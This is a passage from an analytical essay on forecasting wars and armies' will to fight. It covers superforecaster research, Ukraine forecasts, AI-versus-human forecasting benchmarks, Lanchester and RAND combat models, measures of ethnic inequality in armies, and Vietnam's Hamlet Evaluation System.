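Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and began collecting and checking their predictions. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same probability. Simple rules, such as predicting that the recent trend would continue, matched or beat the experts.

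A rule that extends a trend has no variable for morale or legitimacy. The experts were free to consider both, but on average this did not make their forecasts more accurate than the rule's. However, most political trends continue from one year to the next, which favours extrapolation, and the rule will miss the rare cases when a regime or an army collapses.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. One possible reason is that a nuclear programme needs reactors and enrichment plants, while a secession depends more on what a population will tolerate.

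### The Good Judgment Project

Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a tournament, run by the US intelligence community's research agency from 2010 to 2015, in which teams of researchers competed to produce the best forecasts of world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did best. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to training and some to work in teams.

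Tetlock and Dan Gardner report the results in *Superforecasting* (2015). A tutorial that took about an hour to read improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent over a year. In the first year, teams were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. The training advised forecasters to start with how often similar events had happened before considering what was special about the case. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving more weight to past frequencies.

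The project called its best performers, about the top 2 per cent, superforecasters and put them in teams together. According to a review quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), the project's best method of combining forecasts beat professional intelligence analysts, but a plain average of its forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. When each group traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast, the two did about equally well. Much of the project's advantage came from how it combined opinions, which the intelligence agencies could also have done. These results complicate the common claim that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30 per cent.

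### Ukraine: the invasion

Whether Russia would invade Ukraine depended on what losses Vladimir Putin would accept. Metaculus users put the chance at 35 per cent on 12 December 2021, 52 per cent on 18 January and 89 per cent on 22 February, two days before the invasion. Alexander recorded a dip to 44 per cent at the end of January. Users of Manifold, a play-money market, put the chance at 36 per cent on 14 February and barely reached 50 per cent before the invasion. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) records a final forecast of 89 per cent from 174 people on a platform that RAND later ran.

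Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, also had superforecasters working on the question. Alexander looked at a chart comparing the platforms and found that the superforecasters reacted most to the news. He thought Metaculus still came out better, though the questions differed in wording and deadline.

The superforecaster Robert de Neufville said on an 80,000 Hours podcast (2022) that in January he had mistakenly thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine unlikely because it did not make sense for Russia. He said other good forecasters had reasoned the same way. He compared this to what intelligence analysts call mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent sees things as you do. He changed his mind in February, when Russia was moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts, and when he looked at what Putin had been writing and saying for years. Clay Graubard,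 another forecaster on the podcast, had already put the probability of an invasion at 62 per cent around 1 January.

Much of what persuaded de Neufville could be counted or photographed, as Fearon's argument about costly signals would suggest.

### Ukraine: the fall of Kyiv

Forecasters did much worse on the Ukrainians' will and ability to resist. On the first day of the war Metaculus users put the chance of Kyiv falling by 1 April as high as 90 per cent, in line with official American expectations. That Saturday it dropped from 78 to 72 per cent after a defiant speech by President Volodymyr Zelensky and a report that Ukrainian troops had repelled Russian paratroopers. It had fallen to 14 per cent by 14 March and 2 per cent a week later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

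Part of any such fall is automatic, because each week a city survives leaves less time for it to be captured. The third column shows how far the forecast would have fallen for that reason alone if the daily risk had stayed at its 28 February level.

| Date in 2022 | Forecast that Kyiv would fall by 1 April | Forecast if only time had passed | Brier score of the actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
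| 24 February | up to 90% | | 0.81 |
| 28 February | 69% | 69% | 0.48 |
| 14 March | 14% | 48% | 0.02 |
| 21 March | 2% | 33% | 0.00 |

So most of the change came from learning, but it is harder to say whether people learned fast enough. The forecast fell almost every day for two weeks, and Alexander pointed out that a well-informed crowd should not be wrong in the same direction day after day. He suggested that Metaculus's way of averaging old and new predictions might have slowed the fall, but the odds on Polymarket, where traders can profit by correcting an outdated price, fell in much the same way. His readers replied that a steady decline is normal when people are waiting for an event that does not come.

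The crowd may have been learning about Russian troop movements rather than Ukrainian will to fight. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a trader who had helped push the odds down from about 60 to about 20 per cent said the main cause was discovering how inefficiently Russian troops were moving in northern Ukraine. Another forecast supports this account. On 28 February Metaculus users gave a 71 per cent chance that at least three of six big Ukrainian cities, Kyiv among them, would fall by 1 June. On 14 March, when the Kyiv forecast was down to 14 per cent, the six-city forecast was still at 70. People who had concluded that Ukrainians everywhere would fight hard should have lowered both forecasts. Only two of the six cities, Kherson and Mariupol, had fallen by the deadline.

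Some commentators considered resolve but misjudged it. Richard Hanania put the chance of invasion at 65 per cent on 2 February, when Metaculus was at 49, and reached 95 per cent just before it began. He also argued that Russia would get its way because it cared more about Ukraine than the United States did, which left out how much the Ukrainians cared. He used the birth rate as a proxy for their willingness to fight, saying he knew of no country with a birth rate below replacement level that had fought a serious insurgency. Afterwards he wrote that he had expected something like the fall of Kabul, and that Ukraine's record of defending itself since 2014 should have warned him.

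The strategist Edward Luttwak made the opposite pair of predictions. He compared the number of Russian troops with the size of the task and was almost alone in arguing that conquering Ukraine would be very hard. But he was sure that Putin would not try, because "Putin is not a fool". His forecast about the fighting, based on troop numbers, was better than his forecast about whether Putin would invade, which relied on an impression of Putin's character.

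### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, has been the main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters since 2024. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software writes the dataset questions from templates, using data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events in armed conflicts. The market questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgement about a single event.

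AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If data-driven aids failed where judgement is needed, as critics argue, AI should have kept losing on market questions.

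Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputed the comparison. The superforecasters had given their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, although teams had done better in the Good Judgment Project's own trials. The company also objected to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both depend on the kind of data that dataset questions use. Finally, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model may have done little more than repeat them.

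Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes several of its points. The institute says its statistical method for comparing new AI forecasts with the 2024 ones becomes less reliable over time, the ranking may shift as more questions resolve, and the results fit parity better than an AI lead. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least as large as the one observed about two times in five. The comparison also favours the humans in one respect because, as a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted, it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

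*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, examined the copying. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and it gave this to the superforecasters too. The table uses the benchmark's own index, on which higher is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 50.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
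| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it convincingly, but neither lead is significant after correcting for the 527 tests.

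A market price already reflects the traders' judgement of everything, including resolve, so a system that starts from the price also starts with whatever weight they gave resolve. In February 2022, such a system would have started from the crowd's high odds that Kyiv would fall, and its score over hundreds of other questions would still have looked excellent.

Good Judgment gives an example of what someone who relies on market prices can miss. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. This is close to a question about resolve, since it depended on how much financial trouble the Fed would accept to bring inflation down. However, this is a single case chosen by the company itself.

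### Live contests since the parity claim

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Metaculus has a current human baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The bots trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

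De Neufville, who had doubted language models a year earlier, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close to top human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard he printed supports his claim. It showed a bot in first place on 20 August in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and machines. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters matched or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

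The advantage may still vary by subject. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else. It also quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitics, because so much of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. Their argument resembles Gartzke's about the outbreak of wars, and it would mean that when AI matches trained people, both are near the limit of possible accuracy.

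### A tournament on business judgement

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested models on soft evidence, with no price for them to copy. The researchers wrote summaries of 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each summary covered the product, the team and the risks in about 500 words, and left out the project's name and every figure on its progress, such as the number of backers. Each model saw every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answer.

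| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three investors with business-school training | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

Elsewhere the paper reports that the best investor ranked about 60 per cent of pairs correctly. With only 30 projects, chance could just about explain the gap between Gemini and that investor, but not the gap between Gemini and the managers. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67.

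In this tournament, language models weighed prose about a team's credibility and a product's appeal better than people did, which counts against the idea that machines can't use qualitative evidence. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which may have helped the versions of GPT-5 that competed, but Gemini came first without that advantage. The managers were poor forecasters on average but good at spotting the most successful projects. The five they ranked highest raised 85 per cent of what the true top five did, while the best investor's five raised only 50 per cent.

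Kickstarter backers do not hide their intentions from the forecaster, and none of them has to keep paying as costs rise. Csaszar and colleagues say that a contest between rivals who react to each other would be a different test.

### Questions that turn on resolve

No tournament appears to have scored questions that depend on resolve separately. ForecastBench sorts questions by source. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) sorted its questions by topic, with 25 in each, and four models from 2025 did best on geopolitics. They answered 84 to 88 per cent of those questions correctly, against 40 to 56 per cent in finance. These scores are weak evidence against the critics, because a geopolitical question often asks whether something dramatic will happen within months, and the usual answer is no. A forecaster could do well on such questions without considering anyone's resolve.

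Adding news sometimes made the models' forecasts worse. One model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150 per cent by the end of June 2025, but reversed its forecast after it was given headlines that described such a rise as likely. Much of an analyst's evidence about a government's resolve also comes from announcements and rumours.

An overall score can hide a serious weakness on resolve. If one question in twenty depends on resolve, and ignoring it raises a forecaster's Brier score on those questions from 0.20 to 0.30, the score over all questions rises by only 0.005. That difference would be indistinguishable from noise in Dominus's analysis, where the superforecasters' lead over the market price was 0.017, with a margin of error from 0.002 to 0.035. Crowd forecasts may already have a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked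 Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

Separating those questions would also take many more of them than wars supply. A researcher needs roughly 1,100 questions for each forecaster to tell one who is right 80 per cent of the time from one who is right 75 per cent of the time. The outcomes must also be easy to establish, and this can be hard even for events that sound concrete. Metaculus records that its question about whether Russian troops would be in Kyiv in 2022 ended with an ambiguous result. It would be much harder to establish whether a garrison had lost the will to fight.

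Ordinary tournaments also reward only predictive weight. A government deciding whether to train and pay another country's army wants to know how much difference that would make, which is a question about causal weight. Forecasters can approach it through conditional questions, in which they estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and that in November 2026 experts still thought them weaker than the best superforecasters.

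Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead about the effect of training, because donors may choose to train the armies that were already most determined. To measure causal forecasts directly, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. But soldiers in *Freeciv* attack whenever the player orders them to, so the game doesn't test forecasts of willingness to fight.

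## Combat models and war statistics with and without human factors

Soldiers in most military simulations are as obedient as those in *Freeciv*. The best-known mathematical model of combat is simple enough to show why this distorts forecasts of some battles more than others.

### A battle by the square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations to explain why commanders should concentrate their forces. He assumed that every soldier can aim at any enemy and puts enemies out of action at a steady rate. Each side's losses per minute then depend on how many enemies are still shooting.

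Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 800 Red soldiers with equally good weapons, and each soldier hits one enemy every 100 minutes on average. In the first minute Blue loses 8 soldiers and Red loses 10, and Blue's advantage keeps growing. The difference between the squares of the two forces' sizes stays at 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, so when the last Red soldier falls, Blue has √360,000 = 600 left. Blue started with 25 per cent more soldiers than Red and lost half as many.

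Real units seldom fight to the last soldier, and the result can change once the model allows them to give up.

| When each side gives up | Winner | Blue soldiers left | Red soldiers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Blue | 600 | 0 |
| Both at 20% losses | Blue | 877 | 640 |
| Blue at 20% losses, Red at 35% | Red | 800 | 529 |

In the last row, Red wins because it has lost 34 per cent of its soldiers but is still fighting when Blue reaches its limit. If both sides gave up at the same percentage of losses, whatever that was, Red could win only with weapons at least 56 per cent more effective. A model that omits the will to fight therefore gives the wrong winner only if the two sides differ in will. This fits McNerney and colleagues' conclusion that superior capabilities should decide a war when will is evenly matched.

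The size of the effect depends on the equations. The Dupuy Institute, which keeps databases of historical battles, explains that the square law applies when soldiers can aim at individual enemies. If they know only roughly where the enemy is, losses depend on the size of both forces, which gives a linear law. With equal weapons, both sides lose the same number of soldiers. Blue would give up after each side had lost 200, which is 25 per cent of Red's force. Red would need less extra determination to win than under the square law.

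Neither Lanchester's square law nor his linear law describes real battles well. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) fitted the equations to daily records from two of the largest battles of the Second World War. Many versions fitted about equally well, but none fitted very well if each side's effectiveness was held constant. The refitted equations in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already ruled out both laws for the Ardennes. Changing morale could explain why effectiveness varied from day to day, but so could weather, supplies or which side was attacking.

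### When units give up

Many combat models use a crude stand-in for will, in which a unit gives up once its losses reach a set level. Helmbold's *Decision in Battle* (1971) tested this rule for the US Air Force, which was using models that relied on it to estimate the value of air strikes.

The rule fitted the records badly. In one set of battles from 1618 to 1905, the side with the higher percentage losses lost less than 12.5 per cent of its troops in half the battles and less than 20 per cent in 73 per cent of them. If every army had given up at exactly 20 per cent, no battle would have ended with both sides below that level. The true breaking points may have been lower still, because some of the recorded casualties were fleeing troops killed after their army had broken. Helmbold also gives figures from Dorothy Clark's 1954 study of infantry battalions, whose losses over three days ranged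 from 3 to 33 per cent on 30 occasions when they broke off an attack.

An analyst who cannot measure will can still use this range. Suppose each side's breaking point in the Blue and Red battle is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 33 per cent. Red then wins about 27 per cent of the time under the square law, so an analyst who knew only the range could forecast a 73 per cent chance of a Blue victory, whereas a model with fully obedient soldiers makes that victory certain.

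Helmbold did not find a better rule, and he wrote that any model that relied on breaking points was suspect until someone had a better theory. Other analysts had suggested that units also respond to how fast they are losing soldiers, to their own training, morale and leadership, and to how hard the enemy seems to be fighting.

### Dupuy's combat effectiveness value

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and military historian, tried to quantify the quality of troops. His Quantified Judgment Model starts with the strength of each force's weapons and adjusts it for conditions such as terrain and whether the force is attacking or defending. It then multiplies the result by a combat effectiveness value, which covers what Dupuy called the "intangible behavioral or moral factors" that determine fighting quality. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025)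 lists leadership, training, experience, morale, cohesion, fatigue and luck among the factors behind this value.

Dupuy calculated the value from the result of a battle. Suppose the model, before any adjustment for quality, rates army A as 1.5 times as powerful as army B, but the battle ends in a draw. Army B then gets a value of 1.5 relative to A, and the model reproduces the draw.

The calculation would have reproduced any other result just as well. If B held on because of fog or a misread map, an analyst using it would still credit B's soldiers. Kertzer tried to avoid the same circular reasoning when studying resolve. A fitted value becomes evidence only when an analyst derives it from some battles and uses it to forecast others. An analyst could test Dupuy's best-known estimate, that German ground troops in the Second World War were about 20 per cent more effective than their British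 and American opponents, by checking whether it improves forecasts of battles he did not use.

The value is calculated from past battles, so it is unavailable for an army that has not fought for decades, which is often the army a government most wants to assess. It also combines will with skill, so it cannot show whether an army needs better training or a cause worth fighting for.

Gallitelli also reports that two South African mathematicians found discrepancies in Dupuy's formula, and that a Hungarian officer, Zoltán Jobbágy, thought the factors too intangible for anyone to predict battles with them. Even the estimates for well-documented campaigns are open to dispute. In 1997, Christopher Lawrence of The Dupuy Institute published a reply to the Swedish researcher Niklas Zetterling about the values for Italy in 1943.

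Few other combat models have been tested much. A writer for The Dupuy Institute said that comparing one model with three historical cases was more than anyone else had done in 25 years.

### The 1991 Gulf War

Casualty forecasts for the Gulf War were famously too high. RAND's study of national will quotes the analyst Mark Herman, who wrote that the Pentagon's pre-war models "almost universally" predicted heavy coalition losses. Among civilian forecasters, Joshua Epstein, a modeller at the Brookings Institution, expected between about 3,000 and 16,000 American casualties, and the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, expected 45,000, including 10,000 dead. In the war, 148 Americans died in battle and 467 were wounded. Epstein's lowest figure was about five times the actual total, and the Center's figure was more than 70 times the total.

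These errors look like the neglect of will that critics describe, because Iraq's army was large and well equipped, yet its soldiers surrendered by the tens of thousands. Herman argued that a model based on cohesion would have forecast the result better, but he wrote this years after the war, when he already knew the outcome. Epstein's approach did allow for will. Gallitelli lists each side's willingness to endure losses and give up territory among the factors in the model Epstein developed in the 1980s. Adding a variable for will helps only if the forecaster can estimate its value.

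The political scientist Stephen Biddle gave a different explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). Some Iraqi units, especially in the Republican Guard, stood and fought, yet the Americans who fought them suffered almost no losses. At the battle of 73 Easting, for example, Iraqi crews had piled sand in front of their tanks, which marked their positions without stopping American shells, and had posted too few lookouts to warn of an attack. In Biddle's computer simulation of the battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided these mistakes, and also when the Americans didn't have their advanced sights. He concluded that the low American losses came from the combination of better technology and a large gap in skill.

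In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle extended the argument to modern land warfare. He calls the way an army uses its soldiers and weapons "force employment". Since the First World War, the most effective armies have spread out, used cover, kept reserves far behind the front, and had infantry, tanks and artillery support one another. Biddle found that standard counts of population, money and troops predicted the winners of wars little better than chance. An aid that relies on those counts misses something important, but in Biddle's account it is mainly skill, and more determined soldiers would not have saved the Iraqis at 73 Easting.

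### RAND's simulated soldiers

Connable and colleagues tested what happens when simulated soldiers can be afraid, using a set-up described in *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019). They used the Army's Infantry Warrior Simulation, in which two small forces shoot at each other and soldiers normally keep following orders until they are hit. To this they added the general ideas of a psychological model that Steven Silver developed in the 1990s for the commercial computer game *Close Combat*. Each soldier began with traits such as aggressiveness and experience. Coming under fire and seeing friends wounded caused fear, and the soldier's reaction depended on those traits.

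The researchers then ran the same fights with and without the addition, for a total of 7,840 runs across two experiments. In one series of face-to-face fights over varying terrain, at least one soldier in ten fled, and the odds of victory changed in every case. Across the experiments, Hodges and colleagues describe distortions in the original results of about 20 or 30 per cent, and about 60 per cent in a few cases.

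Connable and colleagues had predicted that including will to fight in the simulation would always change the outcome, but this prediction was almost certain to hold. Soldiers in the original simulation could not run away, so any rule that made some of them run, even a wrong one, would change the result and confirm the prediction.

To show that the new version is more accurate, researchers would have to compare it with real fights. The original simulation is wrong because real soldiers do sometimes flee, but the new version could overcorrect. If 5 per cent of soldiers would flee in a real fight, a simulation in which nobody flees is off by 5 percentage points, and one in which 30 per cent flee is off by 25. Hodges and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists for checking such models, because researchers have seldom recorded both how soldiers performed and what pressures they were under.

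A later version, intended for a larger Army simulation called OneSAF, required modellers to choose many numbers. Its rules came from a tabletop game about the battles between the Iraqi army and Islamic State in Mosul. A soldier who fails a check on will may pause before firing again, freeze, run for cover, flee or surrender. In one early test, only a nine-soldier Blue squad followed these rules, and the pause lasted five seconds.

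Soldiers in this version also influence one another, through a formula borrowed from research on opinions in small groups:

new willingness = *a* × (average willingness of comrades) + (1 − *a*) × (own initial willingness)

Here *a* is how much others sway the soldier. Suppose *a* is 0.5, and a soldier who starts at 0.8 sees comrades whose average is 0.4. The soldier drops to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which lowers the average that the comrades see. Panic can therefore spread without any further losses. The formula is reasonable, but if nobody has measured *a* in combat, the modeller has to choose its value, and that choice determines how easily panic spreads in the model.

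Military simulations often omit will, but not for technical reasons, since commercial games have modelled fear for decades. Hodges and colleagues blame the omission on a belief that models of human behaviour are too "squishy" and lack proven science. They compared military simulations with commercial products in a review of 62 games and simulations. Rocky Mountain Navy notes in *Thoughts on commercial wargames in RAND report Will to Fight* (2018), a post on a wargaming blog, that RAND did not choose these at random. The sample therefore shows that the omission is common but gives no reliable estimate of how common.

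Analysts can also overrate will without modelling it. Connable and McNerney (2018) complained in *The Will to Fight and the Fate of Nations* that most analyses of a possible war with Russia simply assumed that Russian soldiers had extraordinary will to fight.

### A national model with 15 variables

RAND's model of governments is a structured list of questions rather than a simulation. McNerney and colleagues started with 42 variables from books, articles and interviews, and reduced them to 15.

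| Role in the model | Variables |
|---|---|
| Factors that shape a government's decisions | Stakes, cohesion among leaders, civil-military relations, popular support, allies, economic leverage, military capabilities |
| Background conditions | Type of government, national identity, economic resilience, length of the conflict |
| Ways to strengthen or weaken will | Diplomatic engagement, indoctrination and messaging, economic pressure, casualties |

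For each of 15 historical conflicts, the researchers answered questions about the variables at the start, at a turning point and at the end. They judged will itself by whether a government accepted greater sacrifices, adapted its strategy and took risks.

The model gives the variables no weights. McNerney and colleagues say they did not scientifically test their hypotheses, and that numbers might create false precision. They still expect a country with more factors in its favour to have stronger will and a better chance of winning, which in effect weights the factors equally. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting separate weights would require data from 225 to 300 wars.

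An analyst cannot simply add up the factors, though, because some can either strengthen or weaken will. McNerney and colleagues found, for example, that casualties can strengthen an enemy's will. The 15 variables also include military capabilities, so an analyst who adds a score for will to a count of tanks may count the tanks twice.

Connable (2022), in *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, explains that RAND designed both models so that the armed forces could modify them for particular uses. This makes them more useful to an analyst who knows a country well, but harder to test, because two analysts may be using different versions of the same model.

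### What the capability index misses

Researchers can test forecasts against the outcomes of past wars. In *How to forecast armies' will to fight* (2020), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita estimates that human will lets the militarily weaker side win four wars in ten. If so, a forecaster who always picked the stronger side would be right 60 per cent of the time. But Biddle's work suggests that skill explains some of those upsets, and allies, terrain and luck probably explain others.

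Political scientists usually measure a country's strength with the Composite Index of National Capability. It averages the country's share of the world total in six categories: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. To compare two countries, researchers divide one country's score by the sum of the two scores. If one scores 6 per cent and the other 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.75.

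Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between countries end. They then used machine learning to combine the same underlying counts into a new score, which was about ten times better at predicting the outcomes. Replacing the ratio with this score in 18 earlier statistical studies usually improved forecasts for cases outside the data used to fit them.

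Carroll and Kenkel improved the forecasts without adding any measure of resolve, so the index's poor performance does not prove that counting fails. Much of the problem came from how researchers had combined the counts. Equal weights predicted students' grades well but failed here, perhaps because the importance of steel or population depends on the period and the opponent.

Even the better score left much of the variation in outcomes unexplained. Resolve may explain part of it, but most disputes end without a clear winner. Those that governments settled beforehand are also missing from the record.

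### Unequal treatment inside armies

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) identifies a cause of poor fighting that researchers can measure before a war starts. He argues that soldiers have less reason to fight for a state that has discriminated against or attacked their ethnic group, and that soldiers from different groups trust one another less.

Lyall measures this with a military inequality coefficient. He gives each ethnic group a score of 0 if the state treats its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminates against them and 1 if it has used violence against them. He then averages the scores, weighting each group by its share of the army. If 60 per cent of an army's soldiers are treated as full citizens, 30 per cent face discrimination and 10 per cent come from a group the state has attacked, the coefficient is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25.

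Using data on 250 conventional wars since 1800, Lyall found that armies with higher inequality had more desertion and defection, lost more soldiers relative to the enemy, and more often used violence to force their own troops to fight. He supports this with detailed studies of nine wars, which trace how mistreatment before a war led to these failures during it.

The measure reduces the risk of circular reasoning because it depends on how a government treated people before the war, not on how its army performed. It also helps link soldiers' will to fight to the skill that Biddle emphasises. An officer who fears that soldiers will desert has reason to keep them close together under watch, which rules out the dispersed tactics that modern firepower demands. An aid that misses the soldiers' grievances may therefore misjudge how well the army can use its tanks.

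However, governments that mistreat minorities may differ from others in ways that also weaken their armies, such as corruption. Researchers must also judge from historical records who belonged to which group and how the state treated them. The coefficient also does not explain why will fails in armies whose soldiers come from one ethnic group or receive equal treatment.

### Asking people whether they would fight

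Another approach is to ask people directly. For *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict* (2017), Ángel Gómez, Scott Atran and colleagues interviewed men fighting Islamic State near the front lines in Iraq and then ran larger online studies. They looked for sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material benefits, and identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group.

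Willingness to make costly sacrifices was linked to commitment to such values and groups, and to readiness to put the values ahead of one's own family. Fighters also considered their side's spiritual strength more important than its material strength. To check the fighters' answers, the researchers compared them with how the fighters had behaved.

These interviews show that researchers can measure at least part of will to fight, even near a battlefield. Their value for forecasting is less clear. The fighters had already joined and stayed, so the sample largely missed people who refused or ran away. The online studies could include far more people, but they mostly predicted what participants said they would do. An intelligence agency would also have trouble interviewing an enemy's soldiers before a war.

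Surveys of whole populations are easier to run but can mislead. In a survey published in 2015, the polling network WIN/Gallup International asked people in 64 countries whether they would fight for their country. About three quarters of Afghans said yes, compared with about three fifths of Ukrainians. The Afghan army collapsed in 2021, while Ukraine's army held out against Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so an analyst who ranked the two armies by these answers would have put them in the wrong order. The question may mean different things in different countries, and the survey was years old by then. It also asked the public, whose readiness to defend the country may have little to do with whether soldiers trust their officers or get paid.

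### Do measures of will improve forecasts?

A fair test would fit one formula to material counts and another to the same counts plus a measure of will, then compare their predictions for wars not used to fit either. No published study appears to have done this. Carroll and Kenkel tested their score on new cases, but the score used only material counts. Lyall's coefficient is probably the best candidate for the added measure, since researchers can calculate it for many armies from information available before the fighting.

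The small number of wars limits what the test could show. Suppose always picking the stronger side is right 60 per cent of the time, as Bueno de Mesquita's estimate implies, and adding a measure of will raises this to 70 per cent. Researchers would need about 180 wars for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Setting aside 180 of Lyall's 250 wars for the test would leave only 70 for fitting the formula. Noise in the measure of will would also shrink its weight in the formula, making the improvement smaller, and a smaller improvement would take more wars to detect.

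Battles are more plentiful, and Gallitelli notes that Lawrence has used a database of 752 fought between 1904 and 1991. But the same armies appear in many of them, so a formula fitted to some battles could seem to predict others because it already reflects which armies usually win. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the formula on whole armies or wars excluded from the fitting, which leaves far fewer than 752 independent cases.

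## Vietnam's measurement systems and the net assessment that followed

Most combat models leave out political loyalty, but American officials in Vietnam tried to measure it every month. South Vietnam's government was fighting for control of the countryside against the National Liberation Front, a communist-led movement whose guerrillas the Americans called the Viet Cong. The war had no front line, so a map of captured ground could not show who was winning. In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, asked the CIA for a computerised system that would show this.

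The Hamlet Evaluation System began with a request from McNamara, partly inspired by a paper system in which the US Marines recorded "intangible" matters such as villagers' attitudes to their government. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* describes how the CIA and its contractors turned that idea into the evaluation system. The usual story leaves this out and holds that McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company, counted what was easy to count and overlooked the enemy's determination.

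### How a hamlet got its score

A three-person team designed and programmed the system in two weeks. It was fully working by spring 1967 and ran until 1973. Each month, an American military adviser in each of 235 districts worked with a Vietnamese official to rate every hamlet there, grading 18 indicators from E (worst) to A (best).

Nine indicators dealt with security: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, and the strength of friendly forces. The other nine dealt with development: local administration, health and education, and the economy. The grades included judgements about popular feeling. A hamlet earned a C for economic programmes if basic ones were under way and people were interested, and an A if most were well advanced "in response to popular demand". Advisers also stated how confident they were, and could describe corruption or how villagers received American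 troops on the back of the sheet.

Clerks in Saigon punched the results onto cards, one for each of 11,355 hamlets, and a machine averaged each hamlet's 18 grades into a single score. Officials then added up the population of the hamlets that scored A, B or C and called those people "relatively secure".

Averaging could hide a serious weakness. Suppose A counts as 5 and E as 1. A hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators averages (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3, which is a C. The hamlet would count as relatively secure because it had good schools and farm programmes.

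The inputs were also weak. On average, each adviser had about 48 hamlets to rate each month. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese, so they relied on local officials, and their superiors pressed them to show progress. This would push scores upwards, whereas the random error in the earlier regression examples pushes readings in both directions.

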